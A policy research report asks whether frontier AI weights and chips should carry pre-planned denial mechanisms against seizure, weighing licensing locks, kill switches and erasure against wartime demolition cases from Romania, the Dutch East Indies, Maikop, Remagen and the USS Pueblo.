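# Should frontier AI weights and compute have pre-planned denial mechanisms against seizure?

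## What is a denial mechanism, and what would it keep from whom?

A denial mechanism is a means, prepared in advance, of making an asset useless to whoever captures it. Retreating armies have long done this by blowing up bridges or driving away locomotives so that the enemy can't use them. US joint doctrine, as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Terrain Denial Fires on the Modern Battlefield*, uses the term "denial measures" for any action that prevents or hinders an enemy's use of land, people or facilities. This report examines whether frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of their time, should have something similar.

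The two main assets at issue are model weights and compute. Model weights are the numbers in an AI model that training adjusts until the model does its task well. Anyone who has the trained weights and suitable chips can run the model. Compute is the specialized chips and data centers that companies use to train and run models. The factories that make the chips also matter, because an invader who captured them in working order could keep making more.

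### Weights and chips as prizes

Weights are valuable because so much work goes into them. The research organization RAND (2024) describes them as the product of computing power, training data and improvements in method, all of which a rival would need to reproduce the model. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, and a state that stole the weights could wipe out years of a competitor's lead. The thief could also remove the safeguards, many of which are in the weights, and pass on an unrestricted version.

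Using stolen weights is cheap by comparison. The thief needs enough chips to run the model and must know its architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which is harder to keep secret than the weights. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

Weights are also easy to duplicate. A frontier model takes up terabytes, which is a lot to send over a slow connection but fits on a few ordinary drives. A copy works as well as the original, and making one leaves the original in place. If an intruder has already taken a copy, destroying the original doesn't recover it and leaves the owner with one copy fewer. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cites models from Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of outright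 theft as of December 2025.

A chip exists in only one place, so once it is disabled, the captor has no duplicate running elsewhere. Chips also come in large numbers, so disabling most of them is useful even if some survive. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized the export of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors to two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. Disabling 99 percent of such a stock would leave a captor with 350 chips, whereas erasing 99 of 100 copies of a model's weights would leave the captor with the whole model.

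### Four kinds of seizure

Seizure here means taking physical control of an asset. It can happen in four ways, which differ in how much warning the owner gets and how long the captor has with the asset afterwards.

The first is military occupation, in which a foreign army seizes and holds the site of a data center or factory. RAND lists military takeover among 38 ways of getting at model weights. It considers the operation not too difficult for a state, whose forces train against much harder targets, but enormously costly and likely to provoke retaliation. No army has done this to a frontier AI site, and RAND's nearest parallel is the attack on a nuclear power plant in Ukraine. Armies usually take time to assemble, so the owner may have days or weeks to act. The occupier then has months or years to work on whatever is left, and protections that would stop a thief may not hold against a state's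 engineers for that long.

A host government can expropriate a foreign company's data center by law or decree, without using force. Short of that, it can use the site as leverage. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that governments may have lawful powers to make companies disclose data or alter operations, and that dependence on foreign sites is costly to unwind. A local manager who wipes equipment after the government has claimed it may be committing a crime where they live, so a denial mechanism for this case probably has to depend on people outside the country.

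An armed raid or a takeover from within is faster. RAND gives two examples. In Chicago, criminals broke into a data facility, incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment worth thousands of dollars, in the site's fourth break-in in two years. In Myanmar, on the day of the 2021 coup, the army sent soldiers into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Both examples weaken any plan that relies on someone in the building pressing a button, because the raiders reach the staff who know where it is first.

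Diversion requires no force. A buyer acquires chips lawfully, or appears to, and passes them to a user who is barred by export law from having them. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, December 2026) describes five US prosecutions involving alleged front companies, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabeled goods. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 is far harder to steal. Nobody reports the loss, because the seller has been paid and may not know about the diversion. A denial mechanism therefore has much chance of working only if it acts by default, when the chip fails to get some permission it needs.

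A mechanism in the chips could therefore apply to all four kinds of seizure. One that erases weights could apply to occupation, expropriation and raids, if it acts before the captor copies them. It is mostly irrelevant to diversion, because smuggled chips normally arrive without the developer's model on them.

Neither mechanism protects against copying over a network. The intruder is elsewhere and the owner's copy keeps working, so often nothing triggers the mechanism. According to RAND, most advanced persistent threats (well-resourced intruders) go undiscovered for years. By the time the owner discovers the theft, destroying the weights would harm only the owner. Disabling the owner's chips would also do little, because the thief can run the model on other chips.

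The defense against copying is to keep the weights from getting out. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out measures for Security Level 5 (SL5), which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The standard calls for a network with no outside connections and for physical limits on how fast data can leave the enclosure that holds the weights. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file would take about 93 days to transfer. Such limits protect against theft over a network but do much less against soldiers who can carry out the drives.

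A denial mechanism offers no protection against an enemy who wants to put a data center out of action rather than capture and use it. In March 2026, for example, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings.

### Disabling, destroying and removing

An owner can deny an asset to a captor by disabling it (which leaves it intact), destroying it, or removing it before the captor arrives.

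Published chip designs mostly aim to disable the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one approach, offline licensing, in which a signed license unlocks a set amount of computation. When the chip has done that much work, it shuts down or slows down until its operator gets a new license from the body that issues them. A captor who cannot get a new license can use only the computation left on the old one.

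An owner can destroy chips or weights physically. For weights, the owner can also use cryptographic erasure, which means storing them encrypted and then destroying the tiny key instead of terabytes of data. Removing chips is straightforward but slow. Removing weights means making sure a copy exists somewhere safe and then erasing the one left behind.

Disabling an asset is reversible if the owner can later restore it to use. Destroying a chip is irreversible, but erasing weights is irreversible only if no other copy exists. An owner who erases one copy while keeping another safe in a second country loses little more than some time, though the second copy is also a second target.

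A reversible lock suits the owner, but it leaves the captor with a working chip and a reason to attack the lock or pressure the authorizer for a license. Physical destruction removes both incentives, but it can't be undone if it is triggered by mistake.

A denial mechanism can act when no seizure is under way (a false trigger) or fail to work when one is (failure on demand). Efforts to reduce one of these failures often increase the other. One example is a dead man's switch, a device that acts when an expected signal stops arriving. *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 Scientific American article by Hall, reports that Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a mechanism of this kind, in which each data-center chip would need a message from the authorities every minute to keep operating. A two-minute network fault would then stop the whole data center.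 Extending the limit to thirty days would keep the chips running through almost any fault, but it would also give a captor up to thirty days' use of them.

False triggers matter more than they may seem to, because seizures are rare but the mechanism can misfire at any time. Suppose, for illustration, that a site has a 1% chance of being seized in any year and that its mechanism misfires once every 25 years on average. Over a century, the owner should expect one seizure and four false triggers. Those false triggers would cause four outages if the mechanism is a reversible lock, but would destroy the site's chips four times if the mechanism is destructive.

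### How denial differs from an "AI kill switch"

In 2026 "kill switch" became a common phrase in AI policy, with more than one meaning. Most often it meant an emergency way to stop an AI system that has escaped human control, as in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A July Lawfare article used it for a government's power to disable a system by cutting off access or updates through sanctions or export controls. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) applied it to a June 12 Commerce Department order that in effect shut down Anthropic's two newest models worldwide.

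The most useful account for comparison is *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 paper by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It defines a kill switch as a way for organizations to quickly shut down a process that they believe is contributing to ongoing harm. Refineries and chemical plants have long had such systems. For AI, the shutdown could happen at many "intervention levels", from the chips and the power supply up to the software and the networks through which a system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical ability to carry out the shutdown and may not be the company that developed the model. Actions at each level range from narrow to broad. A network operator can block a single address or sever many connections, and a data center can disconnect one chip or shut down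 entirely.

Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that if a company controls its servers, stopping a model can be as easy as unplugging a cable. After a seizure, the captor controls the servers and may also control the local power company. The only levels in the CSET account still useful for denial are then those whose owner is beyond the captor's reach and those that act without anyone's order.

The two purposes can still share hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes circuits throughout each chip that block essential operations unless the chip has current authorization, both to defend against theft and diversion and to halt AI development that turns out to be dangerous. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists chip kill switches among the controls a government might apply at data centers. Because a lapsed license stops a smuggled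 chip and a dangerous training run in the same way, a country that installs such hardware for one purpose acquires much of the means for the other, along with the same risk of false triggers.

Shutdown and denial conflict most sharply over weights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill still in committee that September, would require a developer under a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights, while a denial mechanism may exist to erase them. Both aims can be met only if a copy survives where the captor cannot reach it. The two purposes also call for different amounts of force. Feldgoise and colleagues advise policymakers to look for the least disruptive intervention that will halt an incident. That is sensible when the operator still holds the system and can tighten the restriction later, but an owner facing capture may get only one attempt.

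### Four tests

The same four questions apply to all the cases and designs in the following sections, from oil wells to encryption keys.

- Does it work in time? The mechanism has to act between the first reliable sign of seizure and the moment when the captor can copy, move or protect the asset. For a raid that may be minutes.
- What does the captor still gain? Even a successful denial can leave an unexpired license, a forgotten backup, a building with a large power connection, or engineers who know how everything worked.
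- What does the owner lose? This includes the cost of false triggers and of keeping the mechanism ready through all the years in which nobody attacks.
- Who else is hurt? A data center may serve hospitals, banks and other customers with no part in the conflict, and the people standing next to the equipment may be the owner's own staff.

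## What did wartime destruction of industry achieve?

The best evidence on denial comes from the two world wars, when retreating armies wrecked oil fields and governments moved factories out of an invader's reach. Destruction usually delayed the captor but achieved little else. Germany got Romanian oil flowing again in the year after the wells burned, and Japan brought output in the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) close to its pre-war level by the second year of occupation. Maikop, in the Soviet Caucasus, was the only oil field from which the captor got almost nothing.

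Oil differs from AI in a way that affects most of these cases, because an owner who wrecks wells, refineries and storage tanks still leaves oil in the ground, and a captor can reach it after repairing the equipment. Factories are a closer match for chips, because an owner can move them and force a captor to build or buy new ones.

### Romania, 1916

Germany bought much of Romania's oil before 1914, as Gliech (2015) notes in *Petroleum*, and had built up no strategic reserve. Romania's oil fields were therefore an obvious prize when the Central Powers invaded in 1916. Colonel John Norton-Griffiths, a British officer, led the effort to burn the wells in Prahova County before the Germans arrived, according to Europe Centenary's *The evolution of the Romanian economy under the German military administration*.

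Norton-Griffiths received the assignment on November 4, 1916, and reached Bucharest on November 18 after traveling through Scandinavia and Russia, according to Europe Centenary. Two days later the British ambassador asked the Romanian government to authorize the destruction of refineries, wells and reserves, and promised that the Allies would compensate it after the war. The government reluctantly agreed. Bucharest fell on December 6, so the demolition teams had little more than two weeks.

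They still did enormous damage. The fires consumed 800 million liters of crude oil, according to Europe Centenary, and Mental Floss' *Fall of Bucharest, Lloyd George to PM* reports 70 wrecked refineries. The German general Erich Ludendorff called it "a very thorough destruction of the oilfields", as quoted in GEO ExPro's *The Winning of Romanian Oil*.

Even so, the Germans returned many wells to service within six months with help from geologists from Steaua Română, a Romanian oil company, according to Mental Floss. *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg Monarchy's last years, describes a slower recovery, with drilling resuming only gradually at about 200 wells. It puts the available oil at 1,000 tons a day, a quarter of it for Austria-Hungary.

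Europe Centenary gives occupied Romania's oil output as 666,841 tonnes in 1917 and 817,921 in 1918. Gliech puts the whole country's output at about 1.8 million tonnes in each of 1913 and 1914. On those numbers, Germany restored production to about 37 percent of the pre-war level in 1917 and 45 percent in 1918.

Those percentages are rough. Gliech's table gives a similar total for 1917 but only 100,000 tonnes for 1918, about an eighth of the other figure. The higher figure is more plausible, because the Germans still held the fields for most of 1918 and had been repairing them for over a year. Gliech also puts output in 1916 at 900,000 tonnes, half the pre-war level, although the demolitions came only at the end of that year. If that is right, the war had already cut production before the demolitions, and a comparison with 1914 overstates their effect.

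Romania bore the loss for longer than Germany did. After the Germans withdrew in 1918, production took another six years to regain its pre-war level, partly because European demand was weak, according to GEO ExPro. The retreating side had also destroyed large stocks of grain shortly before Romanians came under occupation. The occupiers then forced peasants to work the fields, with up to three years in prison for refusing. The area under cultivation still fell, but Europe Centenary attributes this mainly to Austria-Hungary's requisitioning of draft animals, so it would be wrong to count it as harm from denial.

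### The Dutch East Indies, 1942

When Japan went to war in December 1941, its home production met only about a tenth of its oil needs. According to de Vries's *The Battle for Oil in the Dutch East Indies*, the United States had supplied about 53 percent of Japan's oil imports in 1939 and the Dutch East Indies another 38 percent, but both had since cut off exports. The Dutch knew that Japan was coming for their oil. Japanese forces took the oil island of Tarakan on January 11, 1942, and the refining center of Balikpapan soon afterwards, but did not reach Palembang, on Sumatra, until mid-February.

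Palembang had two large refineries, on opposite banks of a tributary of the Musi River. A Shell subsidiary owned Pladjoe, and the American company Stanvac owned Soengei Gerong. The oil companies had persuaded the army to plan only limited destruction that would spare the main installation, and the local commander wanted to wait as long as possible before carrying out even that. Japan, which had already lost installations to Dutch demolition, dropped almost 600 paratroopers to seize the site by surprise.

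The order to demolish came from Batavia, the colonial capital, in the middle of the night on February 15. In the rush, Dutch troops left Pladjoe's refinery and storage tanks almost undamaged, and the Japanese disarmed most of the charges. At Soengei Gerong, the Dutch held off the attackers long enough to destroy about 80 percent of the refinery.

In February 1942, Japan had just captured one of the largest refineries in Southeast Asia, at Palembang, nearly intact. Yet Papers Past's *Biggest in History*, a press report from that month, said that the paratroopers had failed and that Palembang's oil had been lost in the greatest deliberate destruction in history. It called the Soviet demolition of the Dnieper dam the year before "a mere splash in the bucket" by comparison. Early claims of successful denial deserve some suspicion, especially when they come from the side that ordered the destruction.

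Japan then sent 4,000 oil technicians, about 70 percent of its skilled oil workers, to the colony to make repairs, according to van de Water's *The road to drain or gain* (2023). It also released some Dutch and other Western engineers from internment for a time and set up technical schools for Indonesian workers. Van de Water writes that installations at Tarakan, Balikpapan and Palembang were operating again within weeks, while de Vries says that production at Palembang resumed after six months. They may be describing different stages, since running a few wells and pumps is much easier than running a refinery.

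Oil output across the colony in 1942 was less than half the 1938 level. In 1943 it reached 6.5 million tons, about 90 percent of the 1938 level, but not every field recovered. Time's *Oil*, a 1945 report, says the Japanese never restored Tarakan to its pre-war 400,000 barrels a month. Tarakan had supplied only about 8 percent of the colony's oil, so Japan may have preferred to send its scarce technicians where they could restore more output.

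Later Allied attacks, rather than the Dutch denial effort, eventually cut Japan off from the oil. They sank more and more of the tankers that carried it, and production in 1945 fell to 850,000 tons, about 12 percent of the 1938 level. British aircraft also bombed the two Palembang refineries in January 1945. According to de Vries, these refineries were by then supplying half of Japan's oil and three quarters of its aviation fuel, almost three years after the Dutch had tried to deny them to Japan.

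The people who knew how to run the plants were also valuable to the captors. The Japanese made about 150 oil employees at Palembang work for them for almost a year and then sent them to prison camps. Balikpapan's installations were wrecked in 1942 and again in 1945, and van de Water notes that some factories in the colony were wrecked three times, by the Dutch, the Japanese and then Indonesian revolutionaries.

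### Maikop, 1942

By the time Germany attacked toward the Caucasus in the summer of 1942, its planners expected to find wrecked oil fields because they had already met Soviet scorched-earth tactics in Ukraine. *Too Little, Too Late* (Hayward, 2000) describes the oil brigade they assembled in response, which had 10,794 men, 1,142 vehicles and six aircraft. It had orders to follow immediately behind the combat troops and start repairs. The planners also stressed speed, hoping the army would arrive before Soviet engineers could finish destroying the fields.

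German tanks took Maikop on August 9, six weeks after the offensive began. By then, Soviet rearguards had destroyed hundreds of wells (755, according to the official Soviet history), wrecked the storage tanks and crippled the refineries by removing vital components. Twelve days later, a German inspector reported that only two wells were fit to be developed.

The repairs went badly. On September 8 a brigade official reported that the brigade had found only 4,000 cubic meters of oil in storage and that regular production was at least six months away. The country around the field was ideal for partisans, and the brigade could not bring up heavy drilling equipment until it had new routes. Soviet forces drove the Germans out of the Caucasus that winter, before the six months had passed. Hayward writes that the Axis armies never got more than "a few dribbles" of oil from Maikop.

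Germany may have lost less by this than its leaders thought. Maikop and Grozny, the other main field in the wider region, together produced only about a tenth of Soviet oil. Getting the oil to Germany would also have been difficult. A German report of March 1941 had warned that, even if the Caucasus fields were captured intact, only about 10,000 tons a month could travel overland to Germany. Danube tankers were already full of Romanian oil, and the Black Sea route was not safe. An undamaged Maikop could still have supplied the German armies nearby, which were short of fuel, but it would have done little for the German economy.

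### The Soviet evacuation, 1941

Besides destroying industry, the Soviet Union moved much of it east. More than 1,500 enterprises were moved between the German invasion in June 1941 and the end of that year, and a smaller wave followed in 1942, according to Harrison (2008), in *Industry and the Economy*. Harrison's rough estimate is that up to an eighth of all Soviet industrial assets were moved, with nearly half of the factories going to the Urals. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943* puts the number of large defense enterprises at 1,523. The totals may still rise, since local archives record 329 whole or partial enterprises in the southern Urals alone, more than historians had assumed, according to Stockholm School of Economics' *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance*.

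Historians disagree about how far the government had prepared. Harrison (1992), in *Barbarossa*, says the evacuation had no advance planning, because it had become treasonous to suggest that an invader might get deep into the country. The Stockholm paper says that contingency plans had listed important factories to move away from the border. Both accounts can be true if those plans covered a much shallower invasion than the one that came, and the Stockholm paper also says that nobody had planned for losses on this scale.

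The decision to move factories, at least, came quickly. On the second day of the war Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank factory in Leningrad to look into relocating to the Urals. On the third he ordered the evacuation of the country's main rolling mill for tank armor.

Choosing when to move each factory was harder. The army lost weeks of production during a desperate campaign if managers dismantled a plant too early, and the Germans captured the plant if they waited too long. Some trains didn't go far enough and the front caught up with them, while others arrived where no one expected them. Evacuation trains also competed for track with troop trains going the other way.

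Evacuated factories varied widely in how long they took to restart. The Kharkov tractor factory left in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks. In Chelyabinsk, workers set up a heavy press for tank parts within a fortnight, a job that normally took four to six months. Some factories started running their machines before the walls were built. Others that moved in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers. The Urals and Siberia lacked the housing, food, electricity and transport for so much new industry.

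Moving the factories also deprived the Soviet army of their output when it needed it most. According to Harrison, aircraft production fell from more than 2,200 a month in the third quarter of 1941 to barely more than 1,000 in the fourth, during the battle for Moscow, and monthly supplies of the main medium and heavy tanks fell from 540 to 400. Dismantling the factories was one cause and the loss of coal, steel and territory to the Germans was another, but these figures don't show how much each contributed.

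Arms production began to grow again early in 1942, and by then the moved factories were far beyond Germany's reach. None of the demolitions described here left the owner with anything comparable. Civilians suffered heavily, going short of food, fuel and housing as the government concentrated resources on the relocated arms industry. Stalin had also ordered the destruction of whatever could not be moved, which left less for both the Germans and the millions of Soviet citizens who remained under occupation.

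Evacuating AI chips would pose the same problem. Removing them from a threatened data center denies them to the invader, but the owner cannot use them until they reach another building with enough power, cooling and staff. A government that wants the Kharkov result would have to prepare such a building in advance.

### Thoroughness, skills or time?

The table sets out the cases side by side. Percentages are of pre-war output.

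| Case | Warning | What the owner did | What the captor got | How long the captor held the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1916 | About two weeks from the request to the fall of Bucharest | Burned wells, refineries and stocks | About 37% in 1917 and 45% in 1918 | Nearly two years |
| Tarakan, 1942 | Five weeks from the start of the war | Wrecked the oil field | Some oil, but never the pre-war level | Over three years |
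| Palembang, 1942 | Two months of war, then a last-minute order | Left one refinery almost intact and destroyed 80% of the other | Production after six months; half of Japan's oil by early 1945 | Three and a half years |
| Dutch East Indies as a whole, 1942 | One to three months | Wrecked many sites, with mixed success | Under 50% in 1942, about 90% in 1943 | Three and a half years |
| Maikop, 1942 | Six weeks from the start of the offensive | Destroyed wells and tanks, removed refinery parts | Almost nothing | Under six months |
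| Soviet factories, 1941 | Days to months, depending on distance from the border | Moved over 1,500 enterprises and destroyed much of the rest | Nothing from the plants that got away | Not applicable |

The differences may be because some demolition teams were more thorough than others. Palembang offers a rare test of this, because its two refineries stood within sight of each other and fell to the same army at the same time. The Dutch destroyed four fifths of one and hardly touched the other. De Vries nevertheless describes the damage as easily repaired and says production resumed after six months. The badly damaged refinery may have taken longer to return to full output. Even so, wrecking most of a large plant delayed the Japanese by months, in an occupation that lasted three and a half years.

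More thorough destruction seems to reduce how much output recovers. In the second year of occupation, oil output was about 45 percent of its pre-war level in Romania and about 90 percent in the East Indies. Ludendorff thought the Romanian destruction very thorough, while the Dutch had spared their most important refinery. But even the destruction in Romania left Germany with more than 800,000 tonnes of oil in 1918.

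Shortages of skills and spare parts explain less of the difference in how much output captors restored than one would expect. Japan had almost no oil industry of its own, according to de Vries, yet it restored more output than either of the German occupations did. The Germans restored the least at Maikop, where they had a brigade of over 10,000 men formed for exactly this task. A captor who lacks experts can send for them, train them or force the owner's staff to work. Japan sent most of its skilled oil workers, who were then unavailable at home. At Maikop, equipment was a bigger constraint than manpower because the brigade could not get heavy drilling gear to the wells.

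A shortage of parts could matter much more for chips than for refineries and wells, which engineers can patch with steel, pumps and pipes from elsewhere. A captor that finds a data center full of physically destroyed chips needs new ones, and it would have had less reason to seize the site if it could easily get them. Chips that are only disabled are more like blocked wells, because the captor may be able to restore them.

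The length of the occupation is the explanation that best fits the oil cases. Germany held Maikop for less than six months and got almost nothing. Germany in Romania and Japan in the East Indies had years, and both got substantial output. The brigade's own forecast suggests that Maikop would have been producing by the spring of 1943 if the Germans had still been there. On this reading, the demolition succeeded because the Red Army came back before the repairs were finished. But the length of the occupation does not explain why Japan recovered twice as large a share as Germany had at the same stage. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of the fighting, because the Germans at Maikop were close to an active front with partisans around them, which both slowed the repairs and shortened their stay.

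Transport is a fourth explanation. The East Indies produced 4 million tons of oil between April 1942 and March 1943, but only 40 percent went to Japan, and later Japan ran out of tankers. A captor needs a way to use what it seizes, and the former owner or its allies may be able to keep interfering with that use long after the site has fallen. A chip that needs regular usage licenses resembles an oil field that depends on tankers in this respect, since the owner can keep withholding something the captor needs and doesn't have to do all the damage before leaving.

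The value of a delay also depends on the asset. Oil that Japan could not pump in 1942 was just as useful in 1943, but AI chips and models lose much of their advantage as newer ones appear. A six-month repair delay might therefore harm a captor of AI compute more than it harmed the Japanese at Palembang.

### How much can these cases prove?

The three campaigns of oil destruction are too few to establish a rule. There are also three explanations for how they turned out, and it is easy to find an explanation that fits so few cases. The campaigns also differ in terrain, in the size of the fields and in how the war was going. Nobody knows how much oil the captors would have produced from undamaged fields, so the percentages in the table measure the effects of war and demolition together.

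Selection bias is a further problem. Historians write about these operations because they were large and left good records, some of them written by the people responsible for the destruction. Norton-Griffiths, for instance, wrote the January 1917 report on his own work in Romania. A plant that its owners abandoned intact because nobody ordered its destruction is less likely to appear in a history of scorched earth, so the record probably makes denial look more reliable than it was. But a small site that a captor gave up on may also have left little trace, which would bias the record the other way.

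Even a few cases can show that destroying an industry does not always keep it from a captor permanently. In Romania, the owner's thorough destruction did not stop the captor from producing on a large scale a year later. Japan's recovery of production in the East Indies shows that a captor without much expertise may acquire it. Anyone who claims that a denial mechanism for AI would keep an asset from a captor permanently therefore has to point to a relevant difference between chips or weights and oil wells, such as the difficulty of replacing a chip or the impossibility of reading encrypted weights without the key.

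## Why has prepared destruction failed when needed or gone off by mistake?

Precautions against accidental destruction tend to make failure more likely when destruction is needed. The German army had both problems on the Rhine within five months. In October 1944, an American bomb set off the demolition charges on a bridge in Cologne, months before American troops reached the city. In March 1945, after the army had tightened its rules to prevent another accident, the charges on a railroad bridge at Remagen failed to bring it down, and American infantry crossed it.

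### The Rhine bridges

A bomb hit the chamber that held the demolition charges for the Cologne-Mülheim suspension bridge, and the explosion destroyed the bridge. Cologne did not start rebuilding it until 1949.

The German high command responded with stricter rules, according to *A Rhine Bridge at Remagen*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the war. (The chapter refers only to "a bridge at Cologne", but Mülheim fits the description.) Engineers could now place charges only when the front was within eight kilometers of a bridge. They could not attach the igniters until "demolition seems to be unavoidable". The officer with tactical responsibility for the area also had to give two written orders, one to prepare the charges and one to fire them.

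These were sensible rules for a country under heavy bombing. A bomb that hits a bridge cannot set off charges still in storage, and requiring a written order makes it harder for a frightened junior officer to destroy a bridge his own army needs. But the rules also left most of the work to the last hours before the enemy arrived.

The new order reached Remagen only a few days before the Americans did. On the night of March 6, the American unit approaching Remagen was still 13 kilometers (eight miles) from the Rhine. If the engineers followed the eight-kilometer rule strictly, they could not start placing charges until the next morning, when retreating troops were jamming the bridge.

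It was also unclear who was in charge. Captain Karl Friesenhahn ran the engineers and knew the demolition plan well. Captain Willi Bratge commanded the area only in an emergency, and the antiaircraft troops and local militia answered to other authorities. Major Hans Scheller arrived shortly after 11 a.m. on March 7 to take over from Bratge. Scheller had set out at two in the morning and lost the vehicle that carried his radio.

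Scheller then had almost five hours before the Americans reached the bridge. By 1 p.m. they were looking down on it from the bluffs above the town. Scheller waited because an artillery captain had told him that a battalion was still on its way with its guns, and he did not want to strand it on the wrong side of the river. When American tanks and infantry came close, at about 4 p.m., Friesenhahn set off for the far bank to get the order to fire the charges, but a tank shell knocked him unconscious for 15 minutes. After Scheller finally approved, Bratge waited while a lieutenant wrote down the exact wording and time of the order, and Friesenhahn at first insisted on having it in writing.

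Friesenhahn turned the firing key three times and nothing happened. A sergeant ran onto the bridge under fire and lit the emergency charges by hand. The charges tore holes in the planking, but the bridge stayed up. The Americans crossed on the footpaths, cutting every wire they could find, and almost 8,000 men followed within a day.

The new rules did not make the firing circuit fail. It had passed a test shortly before, and most Germans who knew about the events believed that a lucky shell, probably from a tank, had cut the main cable. The Americans did not investigate at the time and the bridge fell into the river ten days later, so nobody can rule out sabotage. If a shell did cut the cable, the delay mattered, because an attempt before the tanks opened fire might have worked. Most of the delay came from Scheller's decision to wait for the artillery, and the paperwork probably added only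 minutes. Still, a hesitant officer could cite rules that required the engineers to wait until demolition was unavoidable. The accident at Cologne was therefore one of several causes of the failure at Remagen.

Other demolitions on the Rhine worked. The Americans found the bridge at Bonn destroyed when they cleared the city two days later, and the US Ninth Army had twice come close to capturing a bridge. American commanders thought a capture so unlikely that nobody had planned what to do with a bridge if they took one. One failed demolition was enough to give them a crossing, much as one surviving copy of a model's weights would be enough for a captor.

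The German forces then tried to destroy the crossing with 367 aircraft, eleven V-2 rockets, a howitzer firing two-ton shells, and finally seven swimmers carrying explosives, but none of this worked. The weakened bridge collapsed by itself on March 17, killing 28 American engineers, but by then the Americans had floating bridges and no longer depended on it. The official history doubts that Remagen did much to shorten the war, since Germany would have lost anyway, "perhaps just as quickly".

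Hitler had a special tribunal try the officers involved, and firing squads shot four of them, including Scheller. They were punished for being slow, although the high command had made demolition slower after a premature explosion. Officers who heard about the executions had a strong reason to fire their charges early.

Nuclear weapons planners call this conflict the always/never requirement. A weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and must never work otherwise. Permissive action links serve the "never" half by locking a weapon so that the soldiers holding it can't arm it without a code from higher up. They are also denial mechanisms, since a thief wouldn't have the code either. But the lock adds a way for the weapon to fail when its owner needs it, because the code might not reach the soldiers. When time ran out at Remagen, Friesenhahn could waive the written order,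 but a crew can't arm a locked weapon without the code.

### USS Pueblo, 1968

The USS Pueblo was a US Navy ship that collected radio and radar signals off the coast of North Korea. North Korean forces captured it on January 23, 1968, with hundreds of secret documents and four types of code machine on board. The National Security Agency (NSA) later interviewed the crew to find out what they had managed to destroy.

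When North Korea seized the USS Pueblo in 1968, it got between 50 and 80 percent of the classified documents aboard, and the crew had damaged only about 5 percent of the equipment beyond repair, according to NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, which the agency declassified in 2012. The range for documents is wide because the crew had torn up many papers, and nobody knew how many the North Koreans could piece together. Even shredding may not be enough, since the captors who seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 reassembled papers that the staff had shredded.

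Destruction aboard the USS *Pueblo* lasted 20 to 40 minutes and ended when the North Koreans boarded. The crew could have started sooner, since the order to prepare came fairly early, but they waited until the North Koreans opened fire. Mobley (2015), in *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo*, adds that the ship's two Korean linguists were too rusty to follow fast radio traffic. Qualified linguists would have understood 20 minutes before the first shots that the patrol boats were maneuvering to fire. Still, the crew had some reason to wait. American commanders expected North Korea to respect a ship in international waters, and if the patrol boats had only been harassing it, the crew would have wrecked their own equipment for nothing.

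Once the crew started, they had too much to destroy and poor tools. They burned papers in two or three trash cans in a passageway. They ran out of weighted bags and filled laundry bags and mattress covers instead, but threw only one bag overboard. Up to eleven men worked in a cramped room with a few axes and sledgehammers. Their blows to the front panels jammed the machines in their racks, making the parts inside harder to reach. The North Koreans also captured spare parts and repair manuals intact.

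Some of this material should not have been on board. The ship still had code keys from November and December 1967, which the crew should have destroyed by the middle of January. The Navy had mailed a list authorizing their destruction, but the post office returned it as undeliverable. A standing rule required the crew to destroy the keys even without the list, but they didn't. Officials on shore assumed the keys had been destroyed, so nobody checked which old messages North Korea might now be able to read. The ship also carried four code machines of a type it had no keys for.

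A Navy court recommended trying the ship's commander, Lloyd Bucher, and the head of its intelligence detachment, Stephen Harris. The charges included failing to train the crew in destruction, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the case. The Navy secretary later dropped the charges.

The captured code machines did less harm than the documents, because a machine can't decrypt messages without the right key. By the next day, the Navy's other users had orders to stop using the main keys that were on the ship. NSA therefore rated the threat to US communications from the loss of the machines as "zero to minimal". But this protection depended on keys staying secret, and NSA's assessors did not know that the Walker spy ring had been passing keys to the Soviet Union since 1967. Mobley notes that the Soviets might have been able to combine those keys with the captured machines.

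### The spy plane on Hainan, 2001

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E, a plane full of eavesdropping equipment, over the South China Sea. The EP-3E's pilot, Shane Osborn, regained control after the plane fell thousands of feet and landed at a Chinese air base on Hainan Island. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

The main account of what they destroyed is the U.S. Navy and NSA's *EP-3 Damage Assessment*, completed that July. The government has never declassified the full version, but it was among the files Edward Snowden took, and The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) describes it alongside interviews with Osborn and another crew member. The government did release a censored copy, from which CBS News reported that investigators had found no fault with the crew's performance. The full version praises the flying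 but calls the crew's overall performance in protecting classified material "poor", while putting much of the blame on the organizations that had failed to prepare them.

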